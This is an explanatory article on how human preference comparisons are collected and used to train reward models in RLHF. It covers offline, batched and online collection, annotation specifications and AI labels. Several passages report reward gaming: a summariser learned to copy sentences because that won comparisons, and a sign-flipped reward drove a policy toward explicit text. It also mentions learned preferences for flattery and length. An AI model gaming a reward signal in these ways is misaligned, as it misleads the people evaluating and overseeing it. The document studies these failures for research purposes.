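# Human comparison datasets collected before training: how they are built and when they are the right start for reward learning

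## How a reward model learns from recorded comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems, most often language models, on people's judgements of their output. It is used for tasks where nobody can write a formula for success, such as summarising a text well or answering a question helpfully. People compare two or more answers to the same task and choose the best one. A reward model learns from these choices to score any answer. Further training then makes the model that writes the answers, called the policy, more likely to produce high-scoring ones. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), the release of ChatGPT made the method famous, and it is now one of several stages in training language models.

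Each recorded judgement is a comparison. A team can collect all its comparisons before the policy's training begins, or keep collecting them as the policy changes. Researchers disagree about which is the better start for reward learning, and much of the disagreement is about what a reward model can learn from a comparison.

### From a task to a recorded choice

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained OpenAI's language models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post shown in the paper, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is tomorrow, although he previously had a girlfriend for three years. He will cycle to the beach with a girl he met at a festival. The task is to summarise the post in fewer than 48 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write.

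An annotator needs at least two summaries to compare. One is the man's own, in which he mentions a first date after three years in a relationship and says he is terrified. Another comes from a model that had only learned to imitate such human summaries, and is a question about what to bring and do on a beach date with a girl he met a few days ago. Under the project's procedure, an annotator who received this pair would first read each summary without the post and write down what she takes it to mean, which brings out ambiguities that the post would have hidden. She would then read the post and mark, on a nine-point scale, how confident she is that one summary is better than the other.

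The man's own summary could suggest that a long relationship has just ended, and the model's leaves out that this is his first date. If she picks the model's, the training record consists of the post, the two summaries and her choice. The training formula doesn't use her degree of confidence. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same textbook, describes other projects that also reduce graded answers to a win or loss.

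### From the choice to a score

The reward model usually starts as a copy of a language model, to which engineers add a small output layer that turns the model's final internal state into a single number. Call the two summaries' numbers r(A) and r(B), and the difference between them the reward gap. To connect the gap with the annotator's choice, most teams use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p > 0 and that A beats B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e^r and dividing through gives

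P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training simulated robots and Atari game players on people's comparisons of short video clips. The paper likens the formula used here to chess's Elo ratings, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one defeats the other. Under the formula, an annotator usually, but not always, picks the stronger answer.

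Training adjusts the reward model so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. For each comparison this means lowering the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

| Reward gap | Predicted chance that the higher-scoring answer wins | Loss if the annotator chose it | Loss if the annotator chose the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
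| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |

Suppose the reward model had given the man's own summary 1.4 and the other 0.4. The gap of 1 amounts to a 73% prediction that the man's summary would win. The annotator chose the other one, so the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the chosen summary's score up and the rejected one's down. The strength of the push equals the probability that the reward model had given to the outcome that did not happen, here 0.73. Had she confirmed the prediction, the push would have been 0.27 and would have widened the gap a little. (How much lopsided and close pairs teach is a question of its own.)

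The gap between the scores of A and B reflects how divided annotators are. If 73 of 100 people choose A, the average loss is lowest at a gap of about 1. If everyone chooses A, the loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. A single careless label on such a pair can then produce a large loss, about 6 at a gap of 6. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability of either choice at 95% and the loss on any single label at about 3. According to Lambert, a more common precaution is to train for only one pass over the data, so that the reward model does not overfit.

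### From the score to the policy

The policy now writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards summaries that score well. Stiennon and colleagues used an algorithm called PPO, and their runs went through a million summaries. The dataset they released holds 64,832 comparisons, so the reward model scored far more text than the annotators did.

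The policy does not train on the raw score alone. For a post x and a summary y, Stiennon and colleagues used

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π₀ is the imitation-trained model from which it started, and β sets the price of moving away from that start. The penalty grows as the policy makes a summary more probable than the starting model would. It keeps the policy near the kind of text that the reward model saw in training. With β at 0.05, their larger policy ended at an average log-ratio of 14, so the penalty took about 0.7 off its average score, less than one unit of reward gap.

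That penalty restrains the policy only lightly. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) shows that the policy that maximises R gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r(x,y)/β). At β = 0.05, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds of the better answer over the other by e^20, or nearly 500 million, even though people would split 73 to 27 on that pair. Real training stops well short of this optimum but pushes the policy towards it, which is why small errors in a reward model are such a concern.

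For the man with the beach date, the trained policy wrote a summary that mentions his first ever date, the cycling, the request for tips and his nerves. Across the dataset, annotators preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to the human-written ones 61% of the time. For an imitation-trained model ten times that size, the figure was 43%.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a policy on the same comparisons without a separate reward model. It replaces the score r in the Bradley–Terry loss with β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]. Training on each comparison raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model π₀. Because both methods use the same comparisons, evidence about comparison data comes from experiments with both.

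### What the scores leave open

The comparisons fix only the differences between scores for answers to the same task. Adding 100 to the score of every possible summary of the beach post would leave those differences unchanged, so the predictions and the loss would stay the same. If a summary of one post scores 3 and a summary of another post scores 1, no annotator has judged that the first is better. The network uses the same weights for both posts, so its scores across tasks are unlikely to be arbitrary, but the data can't be used to check them. Researchers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon and colleagues, for example, shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0.

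Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a task hardly matters for training the policy, because the policy only has to choose among those answers and the constant cancels out of the formula for the best policy. It matters when someone reads the score as a grade, for example by keeping every answer that scores above 2 and discarding the rest.

The labels also don't record whether the chosen answer is good. It only has to be better than its rival, and Lambert points out that both may be wrong. A reward model can still learn from such a pair, but it learns which fault is worse. Ziegler and colleagues ran into a similar problem. When they checked 30 summaries of Reddit posts by their starting model, only 6 were accurate. The model was accurate where it happened to copy sentences from the post, so, on one of the two explanations they offer, copying won comparisons and training reinforced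 it. The final policy copied whole sentences 71% of the time. Labelers may have preferred copying only because the other summaries available were worse.

### Why teams ask for comparisons rather than scores

Most teams don't ask for direct scores, say from 1 to 10, because people score inconsistently. Scores would otherwise seem to fix both defects, by putting answers to different tasks on one scale and marking two bad answers as bad. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially for the movements of simulated robots. Ziegler and colleagues had the same difficulty when they asked people for absolute scores on text. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives a plausible reason. Someone who scores a single answer compares it with an unstated baseline, which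 may shift, whereas a pair makes the baseline visible.

The observation is believable, but it rests largely on researchers' experience. The best-known related experiment didn't test it, because Christiano and colleagues replaced the human with a program that knew the true reward and always labeled consistently. They compared a reward model trained on the program's comparisons with one trained on its exact reward totals. On the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied so widely in size that exact totals were hard to fit. On the Atari games, where the researchers had already reduced the rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label did consistently better. The experiment is therefore evidence about how easily a network learns from each kind of label, but not about how consistently people provide them.

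Comparisons also provide little information. One choice between two answers carries at most one bit, however long the annotator spent reading. Kaufmann and colleagues cite evidence that reward models trained on such labels tend to attribute an answer's success to incidental features. To get more information from each reading, Ziegler and colleagues showed annotators four candidates at once and asked for the best. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues had annotators rank several outputs, and a ranking of four contains six pairs. Lambert reports that teams often keep scores as supplementary data, and that in some datasets, scores are converted into comparisons by pairing the top-rated answer with a lower-rated one.

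### Offline, batched and online collection

A reward model learns from comparisons in the same way whichever model wrote the candidates. Which model writes them depends on when the team collects its comparisons, and there are three main arrangements. Suppose a team can collect 60,000 comparisons over nine weeks.

| | Weeks 1–3 | Weeks 4–6 | Weeks 7–9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Annotators judge all 60,000 pairs, none of them from the policy in training | The team trains the reward model, then starts on the policy | Policy training continues with no new labels |
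| Batched | Annotators judge 20,000 pairs from the starting model; the team trains the reward model and the policy | Annotators judge 20,000 pairs from the new policy; the team retrains both models | The team repeats the round with the latest policy |
| Online | Annotators judge a first set; policy training begins | Annotators judge the policy's answers as it changes; the team keeps refitting the reward model | The same loop continues until training ends |

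Christiano and colleagues collected comparisons online, with annotators labeling while the policy and the reward model trained. Ziegler and colleagues tried both fully offline and fully online collection. In their online runs, they kept at least 1,000 requests queued for the annotators, paused the policy whenever labels fell behind, and retrained the reward model 19 times after first fitting it. They recommended collecting labels in batches as a compromise. The reason to move away from offline collection is that a policy that has changed a lot may write answers unlike any in the dataset.

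Lambert describes commercial contracts under which a data vendor delivers comparisons every week for six weeks. Collection under such a contract is still offline if the starting model wrote all the candidates, however many deliveries there are.

Stiennon and colleagues write that they moved entirely to the "offline" setting, but they alternated between sending out large batches of comparisons and retraining their models on everything collected so far. Their candidate summaries came from a succession of models, some of which had already been selected or trained with earlier reward models. Ziegler and colleagues would call this batched collection, so the success of the Reddit summaries is poor evidence for using a dataset that is never updated. InstructGPT comes closer to using such a dataset, because most of its comparisons came from models trained only on human demonstrations. The rest came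 from policies trained with reinforcement learning, and Ouyang and colleagues note that a team can repeat the cycle of comparison and training indefinitely.

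## Three views on where preference data should come from

Teams disagree about when to collect comparisons and who should make them. Some want a fixed human dataset, some want people to keep labeling as the policy changes, and a growing number would let an AI model do the labeling. This last group still has to decide when to collect labels, since an AI model can label at any time.

### The case for fixed human data

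Much of the case for separating data collection from training comes from Ziegler and colleagues, who initially thought online collection would be crucial. Online collection did produce their best summaries, but offline collection did about as well on simpler style tasks. They planned not to use online collection again, because of three problems.

The software was complicated because label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran inside one distributed system, and a bug in any part broke the whole run. Runs were also hard to debug, because the researchers couldn't easily change one component while holding the others fixed. Often they had to go offline for a while, for instance to train a reward model on its own. Finally, Scale AI, which supplied the annotators, assessed them while their labels were already being used in training, so the reward model might have trained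 on a careless annotator's choices before Scale AI identified that person. Drops in quality often became apparent only after a run had finished.

Online collection also weakened the tests of annotators. Scale mixed test items with agreed answers into the real work, and these items contained text from the starting model. As the policy changed, its text looked less and less like the test items, so annotators could in principle tell when Scale was testing them.

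### A summariser that learned to copy

Detecting the bad labels late may have done real damage. The policy, trained with 60,000 labels, copied whole sentences more often on news articles (98% of the time) than on Reddit posts (71%). Annotators still preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. But a program that just copies the first three sentences did better against the human summaries, winning 97% and 89% of the time. It also beat the trained policy, by 55 to 45 on Reddit and 60 to 40 on news.

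Part of the explanation is harmless, since a copied sentence is usually accurate and the instructions didn't mention copying. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 of the policy's summaries from each source, 26 of the Reddit summaries and 29 of the news summaries made only claims that the text supported. That could explain why copying beat the inaccurate summaries of other models but, as they admit, not why it beat summaries by people. They suspect that some annotators looked for copied sentences, which is a very quick way to check a summary, and that the online setting kept the researchers from noticing.

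The suspicion is plausible, but their experiments can't confirm that online collection was the cause. They had planned everything around online collection, so they gathered even their offline labels with the same fast turnaround and had no slowly collected, carefully checked dataset for comparison. The win rates don't provide that evidence either, because annotators from the same company supplied the training labels and judged the results. A high win rate shows that the policy pleased these annotators, regardless of what criteria they used.

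Their solution was to collect data in batches and freeze the reward model while the policy trains. Since no training run depends on new labels, each batch can take as long as the checks require. Researchers can also work on the reward model separately. They can retrain it from scratch each time because human data is so expensive that the dataset will always be small.

### Batches and closer contact with annotators

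Six of the eight researchers tried this a year later, in the project on Reddit summaries by Stiennon and colleagues. They moved to large batches and also changed how they dealt with annotators. New annotators went through paid training on a shared set of summaries, and for some pairs they learned immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough. They answered annotators' questions in a shared chat room, held office hours and sometimes discussed disagreements on video calls. They paid by the hour, so annotators gained nothing by rushing. Annotators ended up agreeing with researchers about as often as researchers agreed with one another.

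These annotators' judgments give some idea of what had gone wrong before. On Reddit posts, the earlier annotators had preferred the copied opening to the human summary almost every time, but Stiennon and colleagues report that simple copying did poorly with the new ones. This fits the suspicion about shortcuts, although the comparison isn't clean because the later project had filtered out very short and low-quality human summaries. On news articles, the new annotators still preferred the first three sentences to the human summaries, and the researchers generally agreed with them when they checked by hand. The copied openings were about 50% longer and so covered more of the article. Careless annotators are therefore a better explanation for the Reddit result than for the news result, where the human summaries may have been worse.

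Collecting labels in batches also doesn't fully explain why the later policy no longer just copied, because Stiennon and colleagues also used much larger models and started the policy from an imitation-trained one. The earlier project had also tried starting from an imitation-trained model, with labels collected online, and the resulting policy copied whole sentences only 6% of the time on Reddit and 30% on news. The starting model may therefore have mattered more for copying than the timing of the labels.

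Better labels made the training set expensive, requiring thousands of annotator hours and a lot of the researchers' own time. The team didn't have the budget to spend as much again on human-written summaries, so it could not test whether a model trained to imitate that many good examples would have done as well.

### What a dataset that stays still is good for

*RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, treats offline collection as part of the method's basic design, on the grounds that collecting so much feedback in real time during training would be costly and impractical. This is a good reason to have a reward model, but a weaker reason to collect every label in advance. The online and offline summarisers of Ziegler's team had the same budget of 60,000 labels, and online collection added the need for people on call and a training system that waited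 for them.

One of the better reasons to use a fixed dataset is that people can examine it before it affects a policy's training. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) describes a method for turning an existing preference dataset into written principles that explain the annotators' choices. AI annotators then test how well the principles account for the data, and readers can check the principles for biases. If this method had existed in 2019, it might have produced a principle like "prefer the summary that copies the text" early enough for the instructions to be changed.

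A fixed dataset also allows fair comparisons between methods. Stiennon and colleagues trained reward models of seven sizes, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on between 8,000 and 64,000 of their comparisons. Doubling the data raised accuracy on held-out comparisons by about 1.1%, and doubling the model's size raised it by about 1.8%. In an online system, each reward model would have pushed its policy towards different answers and so collected different labels, and the team could not have separated the effect of size from the effect of data. The order of the data and the random starting weights also affected the results, so the team trained each reward model between three and ten times and kept the best, which is easy only when the labels have already been collected.

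The third advantage is that anyone can now train a reward model on the team's released comparisons without hiring annotators. However, people who favour fresh data think that such a dataset is often of little use for somebody else's model.

### The case for collecting during training

A dataset of the starting model's answers can correct only the mistakes that appear in those answers. Policy training then pushes the policy toward whatever the reward model scores highest, including answers it overrates. Suppose a reward model for summaries has learned to give higher scores to summaries that mention the writer's nerves. This does little harm in the dataset, because most summaries that mention nerves describe a nervous person. But the policy might learn to mention nerves in every summary, and few pairs in the dataset would show that this is wrong. Annotators reading the current policy's summaries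 would start to reject them, and the next update would correct the reward model.

Fixed data can also waste labels. If the policy soon stops inventing facts, it gains little more from thousands of comparisons in which the rejected response invented a fact, and nobody has labeled the subtler differences between the responses it now produces.

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, want to choose the comparisons as well as keep them current. They belong to Benjamin Van Roy's group at Google DeepMind, and their position is that a label is worth most where the reward model doesn't yet know the answer. For each task, their policy writes 16 answers, which make 120 possible pairs, and the system has to pick one pair for labeling. To measure what the reward model doesn't know, they give it 100 additional small networks, which start from different random weights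 and each make their own prediction. The system picks the pair on which these predictions vary most, that is, the answers Y and Y′ to task X that maximise

Var_Z [P(Y preferred to Y′ | X, Z)],

where Z is the number of the network making the prediction.

Picking the pairs with the highest variance is different from picking those whose predicted split is closest to even. If all 100 networks predict that people would split evenly between two answers, the variance is 0, and another label would add little information. If half of the networks give the first answer a 90% chance and half give it 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a single choice is evidence against one half of the networks. In one of their examples, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the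 most informative is "positive" and "Neutral."

A team that labels everything in advance has no trained reward model to consult in this way, but one that works in batches can consult the model from the last round, as Ziegler's team had already suggested. Asghari and colleagues accept that batches improve on offline collection, and that shorter rounds improve on it more. But they object that every round requires training new models from scratch, which takes a great deal of computation when rounds are short. Their system instead adjusts both models slightly after every 64 choices.

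In their experiment this needed less than a tenth of the labels that offline collection did, but the labels came from another reward model, trained on real human feedback, instead of from human annotators. A simulated annotator answers immediately and doesn't get careless, so the experiment didn't test the quality-control problem that made the earlier team give up online collection. Some of the difficulty of debugging also remains. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier online methods tend to collapse after a number of batches, and they had to change the training rule to prevent this.

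On the other hand, annotators who see live output could raise an alarm. In the 2019 project, a bug reversed the sign of the reward while the policy continued to write fluent text. Annotators had instructions to reject sexually explicit continuations, so the reversed reward favoured such continuations, and the policy learned to write nothing else, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting every annotator stop a run, much as workers on a Toyota production line can stop it by pulling a cord.

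Lambert takes a more moderate position. He thinks the best comparisons are between answers from the current family of models, such as the checkpoint the team is about to train further. Different models write differently, so he expects labels on answers from a closely related model to be more reliable for the kinds of answers that come up in training. He cites research in which such data worked better than popular datasets that pool answers from many models. He also points to early versions of Claude and to Llama 2, whose developers ran several rounds of RLHF. But he admits that the need for such data is not well documented, and the fact that successful developers repeated the process is only weak evidence that they had to.

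His advice is compatible with a fixed dataset, as long as the team's own starting model wrote the answers. The team can still collect all its comparisons before training, inspect them and keep them unchanged. The advice is mainly an argument against borrowing another team's comparisons, which can't be expected to work equally well.

### What it takes to buy human comparisons

Both views depend on a team being able to get good human labels. Lambert's account of buying them from a data vendor suggests that this is hard. Vendors have more demand than they can meet, and they favour customers with large budgets or well-known names. Some have failed to deliver what they agreed to until the customer threatened legal or financial action. The standard contract often forbids the customer to release the data, so other teams lose one benefit of a fixed dataset, the ability to reuse it.

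Once the contract is settled, the team and the vendor agree on detailed instructions, including corner cases and priorities. The team may need to book annotators for high-demand subjects, such as mathematical reasoning and coding, weeks ahead. If it then realises it should collect the data later, it often can't just postpone, because the vendor has already scheduled its annotators.

Lambert describes a six-week contract with weekly deliveries that costs about $500,000, which he counts as a smaller one. The two sides spend the first weeks calibrating the goals and the method, and the team should expect to discard a larger share of these early batches. By the fourth or fifth week, the data should visibly improve the model. If all six batches were the same size and the team discarded half of each of the first two, each comparison it kept would cost 20% more than if it had kept them all.

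This schedule suits batched collection. A week is long enough to read a delivery and correct the instructions before the next one, which Ziegler's online system didn't allow. A team that can retrain within the week can also use its newest model to write the next candidates. But the team needs a working training pipeline before the first delivery, and a first-time team may not have one that turns comparisons into a better model. In that case the deliveries still continue, with candidates from models the team has little confidence in. Lambert thinks millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model.

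### The case for AI labels

The main appeal of getting preference data from an AI model is that no one has to hire human annotators. *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes the cost of human preference data as a key limitation of RLHF. It traces the AI alternative to Constitutional AI, a 2022 method in which a language model compares answers according to written principles. The paper goes further by proposing a reward that needs no judge and is derived directly from the probabilities a model assigns to words.

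According to Lambert, human data was the only viable choice when the first models went through RLHF, because no model could give reliable feedback. Lambert's lecture slides, *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, date the change to the arrival of models as capable as GPT-4, when AI-generated data became good enough to train on. This made experiments much cheaper and opened the field to teams that couldn't afford human data. AI-generated data is also much faster to collect. A team that finds a mistake in its instructions can correct it and relabel everything, whereas the customer in the six-week contract has to wait for the next delivery. Collecting more AI labels takes only more computing, while the hours of human labeling grow in proportion to the number of labels.

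The speed of AI judges also matters to the dispute about when to collect labels. Online collection was difficult largely because a training run had to wait for people, and the people had to hurry. An AI judge involves hardly any waiting, so those who want labels on the current policy's answers have the most to gain from it.

The usual objection to AI judges is that their mistakes tend to be systematic. The summary of the synthetic data chapter in Manning's edition of Lambert's book gives the rule of thumb that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI preference data has low noise and high bias. More labels can reduce noise. If annotators are right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. But if a judge favours longer answers, asking it three times won't remove that bias, and a reward model trained on its labels can learn the same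 bias.

This is only a rule of thumb, though, and the copying summariser is a reason not to rely on it. If annotators shared a shortcut, their errors weren't independent, and a majority vote would have confirmed the mistake. Lambert himself lists several biases that human labels can pass on to a model, including a preference for long answers and for flattery. At most, human labels have the advantage that different people are less likely to share a bias than repeated calls to one model are.

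### Whether a human dataset is still the usual start

A human comparison dataset is probably not the right start for a new team in 2026, at least if the team would have to collect it itself. In his chapter on preference data, Lambert writes that many who take up RLHF for a new project skip human data and use AI labels, ready-made reward models or other ways to avoid collecting it. The observation is recent, since an edition of his book is dated 27 February 2026. The introduction to Part 3 of the Manning edition also says that AI-generated data is increasingly replacing human annotation.

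*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for training a language model after its initial pretraining, is an example of this approach. Its developers had a policy of commissioning no new annotation. They considered three public preference datasets and chose HH-RLHF, which Anthropic had released in 2022. They trained only on its tasks and used the human choices to analyze the data. An openly available reward model scored everything that the model wrote during training. Training on the unfiltered set of tasks noticeably weakened the model's other abilities, especially coding.

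This is limited evidence about the merits of human data. Lambert is reporting what he has seen as a practitioner, and he gives no count of teams. He also attributes the omission to the cost and difficulty of collecting data, so it is poor evidence that AI labels are better. And a team that downloads a reward model still depends on fixed comparison data. Somebody else collected the comparisons, from people or from a model, and the team inherits their choice of tasks, candidates and instructions.

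The largest developers may work differently. Lambert writes that professional workforces produce the datasets for the most popular language models, but that outsiders don't know the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models. As of 2026, he knows of no open model whose developers have released both all their human preference data and their methods for collecting it. Much of the other human work now goes into writing tasks and into problems at the edge of what models can do.

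### Where the views part

A team choosing between these approaches will meet the disagreements in roughly this order:

- How much the instructions can settle in advance. Offline collection needs them to be nearly right before most of the labels arrive, while a team that labels in rounds can revise them. An AI judge can't ask the researchers what they meant.
- Which tasks deserve labels, when nobody has yet seen where the trained policy will fail.
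- Which model should write the candidates, how different they should be, and whether the reward model's own uncertainty should decide which pairs people see.
- How much better labels become when annotators have time, training and somebody to ask. The two OpenAI projects suggest that it is a lot, but too much else changed between them to be sure.
- How soon bad labels come to light, and whether the tests for them still work once the policy's answers have changed.
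- How far a policy can move before old comparisons start to mislead it, and whether another batch is enough or the labels have to keep coming.
- Whether the consistent errors of an AI judge do more harm than the scattered errors of people, and on which tasks.

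## What annotators are told to prefer

Before anyone compares two answers, the team has to decide what counts as better and write it down in an annotation specification. The team can fill the specification with rules so that every annotator applies the same standard, or leave most of the standard to the annotators. This decision is hard to reverse with offline collection.

### Applying a rule or giving an opinion

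Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) named the two approaches prescriptive and descriptive annotation in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In prescriptive annotation, the team writes down one belief about the right label, and annotators apply it whether or not they share it. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own opinions, so the dataset works like a survey.

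A social media company that wants a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive labels. Descriptive labels suit a researcher who wants to study how opinions differ between groups, or to train a model that predicts each group's judgment separately. They are a poor basis for training one specified behaviour, and keeping only the majority label discards the minority views they were collected to record.

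Disagreement between annotators also means different things under the two approaches. Under a prescriptive specification, either an annotator made a mistake or the rules have a gap, and the team can fix both. Under a descriptive one, the disagreement may be what the team wanted to measure or it may be carelessness, and the team has no agreed answer to help tell which.

Röttger and colleagues object most to datasets that neither encourage annotators to use their own judgment nor hold them to one standard, and a team training a reward model can easily end up with one. If annotators apply different standards, the reward model's scores average over them. A 60–40 split may mean that everyone found the two answers close, or that 60% of annotators care most about accuracy and 40% about tone, and one label per pair isn't enough to tell which.

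Röttger and colleagues asked 60 crowdworkers in Britain to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. They chose posts on which earlier annotators had split two to one. They divided the workers into three groups of 20 and gave each group different instructions.

| What the group received | Average agreement between annotators | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A request for their personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
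| Detailed guidelines on what counts as hate speech | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| A one-sentence definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement corrected for chance, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators agreed 73.9% of the time, but the kappa of 0.20 implies that they used one label far more often than the other. Random labels in the same proportions would have agreed about 67% of the time.

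The group with the one-sentence definition is the most instructive for reward learning, because its members knew they were supposed to apply a criterion, yet they agreed with each other no more than people who were simply giving their opinions. A team that writes "choose the more helpful answer" and adds a sentence about helpfulness has probably collected opinions too.

The gain from detailed guidelines may not carry over in full to a general assistant. Labeling hate speech means answering one yes-or-no question, while an assistant's specification has to cover poems, tax questions and computer code. High agreement also shows only that annotators applied the same rule, which could be a bad one.

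### InstructGPT's rules and their order of priority

OpenAI's specification for InstructGPT is fairly prescriptive. In the excerpt that Ouyang and colleagues published, annotators have to judge whether outputs are helpful, truthful and harmless, with examples of each. A helpful output answers the question the user meant to ask, doesn't ramble, and doesn't assume that "football" is the American game. A truthful summary adds nothing to its source, and a truthful answer to why Hillary Clinton went to jail corrects the false premise. A harmless output avoids abuse and bad real-world advice, and contains sexual or violent material only if the user asked for it.

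These aims can conflict, so the excerpt includes a rule for trade-offs. In most cases, annotators should prefer the more truthful and harmless output. They should choose the more helpful one only if it is much more helpful, is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and doesn't concern a high-stakes subject such as medicine, law, therapy or loan applications. For example, a thorough packing list for a hike that gets the weight of a tent slightly wrong should be preferred to an accurate list with only three items. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, annotators should prefer the short, accurate answer. They still have to decide what "much" and "slightly" mean. In borderline cases, they ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant who was trying to help.

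However, this rule comes from the final evaluations. When the contractors labeled the training data, they had instructions to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness, so the reward model learned different priorities from the ones people later used to judge the policy. Ouyang and colleagues write that they really care about truthfulness and harmlessness, but that training for them would have meant teaching the model to refuse some requests. Which requests it should refuse depends on the application, and it might have started to refuse innocent ones.

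"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" says that perhaps the greatest limitation of the InstructGPT models is that they usually follow an instruction even if doing so could cause harm. When a user asked for maximally biased text, InstructGPT wrote more toxic text than a GPT-3 model of the same size. One would expect this from labels that put helpfulness first, but OpenAI didn't train a second model with the priorities reversed, so the cause isn't certain.

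The specification also changed during the project. At first annotators rated whether an output was "potentially harmful", but this required too much speculation about how somebody would use it. OpenAI replaced the question with narrower ones that an annotator could answer from the text, such as whether it contains violence or denigrates a protected group.

All 19 annotators who answered a survey agreed that the instructions made their task clear, but the training annotators agreed with each other on only 72.6% of comparisons. Some of the disagreements were surely over near-ties, though even clear instructions evidently leave a lot unsettled.

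### Anthropic's looser instructions

Anthropic took nearly the opposite approach when it collected the HH-RLHF data. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) say they didn't aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words "as they see fit". The workers chatted with a model, saw two responses at each turn, and chose the more helpful and honest one. The researchers hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would be about as useful as a smaller dataset with more checking.

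Bai and colleagues collected judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they didn't need a rule for trading one against the other. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response. The conflict between the two goals reappeared in training, where reward models trained mainly on one kind of data did much worse than chance on the other. A model trained on both learned to favour help in ordinary conversations and refusal in harmful ones. They later regretted asking for the more harmful response. It suited the study of bad behaviour, but conversations that got steadily worse were probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour, and they advise others to ask for the better response.

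Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of some 320 comparisons, which they call poor; chance agreement would be 50%. InstructGPT's figure of 72.6% is the agreement among annotators who had passed a screening test that partly measured their agreement with OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic chose its workers by the quality of their writing, and its researchers suspect that the 320 comparisons were harder than usual. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that Anthropic's loose instructions lowered agreement.

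The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, although it had learned only from the crowdworkers' choices. Training on many people's labels seems to have averaged out some of their individual errors.

Anthropic's instructions also included firm rules. Workers on the helpfulness task could follow a link to a longer page with these rules and worked examples. Anthropic told them to check specific claims, distrust web addresses (the model had no internet access and often made them up) and never reward an invented fact. In one example, a user asks how much flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. Anthropic rejects an answer of $317 and prefers one that acknowledges having no current prices and gives a rough estimate.

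Workers still often preferred responses with dead links. Bai and colleagues write that they hadn't expected much fact-checking, even though the instructions on the linked page included it. Most of the data came from workers who were paid by the task and so had a reason not to open every link. Instructions may have little effect if they take minutes to follow and workers choose a response in seconds.

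By Röttger's standards this is the middle ground without a clear use, but the data proved useful. A reward model trained on it chose the right answer in 86% of cases on a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, where people average 75%. Röttger and colleagues were thinking of classifiers for hate speech and similar tasks, and their verdict seems too harsh for reward models. The reward model's three most confident mistakes on the test do fit their concern, though. In each, it scored a polished but misleading answer above an honest admission of ignorance, and a worker would have had to check the facts to get such pairs right. Another possible reason, Bai and colleagues suggest, is that researchers wrote the misleading answers, while the reward model had trained only on text from models.

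Neither project shows how much the specification matters, because the tasks, annotators and models also differed. Ouyang and colleagues call for more study of how different instructions affect the labels and the final model. A direct test would be to give two groups of annotators the same pairs with different specifications, then train a policy on each group's labels.

Until somebody tests this, prescribing what annotators should prefer looks like the better default for a team that can afford only one label per pair, because its reward model would average away any differences of opinion. But the rules can't settle every case, since that would amount to a formula for a good answer, which nobody can write. It makes sense to write rules for the conflicts that the team can foresee and has a view on, and to leave the rest to annotators.

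### A written criterion for each pair

Another option is to attach a separate criterion to every comparison. In *Omni-Reward*, Jin, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 3,725 such judgments on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Annotators wrote criteria for each task, and three of them then judged which answer was better by each criterion, or whether the two were equal. A pair of generated images has 7.6 criteria on average, and the preferred image may change from one criterion to the next. Annotators with different priorities, such as realism or colour, therefore no longer have to agree on a single label.

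The method takes a lot of work. Jin and colleagues discarded 23% of their samples because the criterion was too vague or too specific, and another 15% (nearly one in five of the rest) because annotators couldn't agree on the winner. The annotators were three doctoral students who co-wrote the paper, so they presumably understood the task better than most annotators would.

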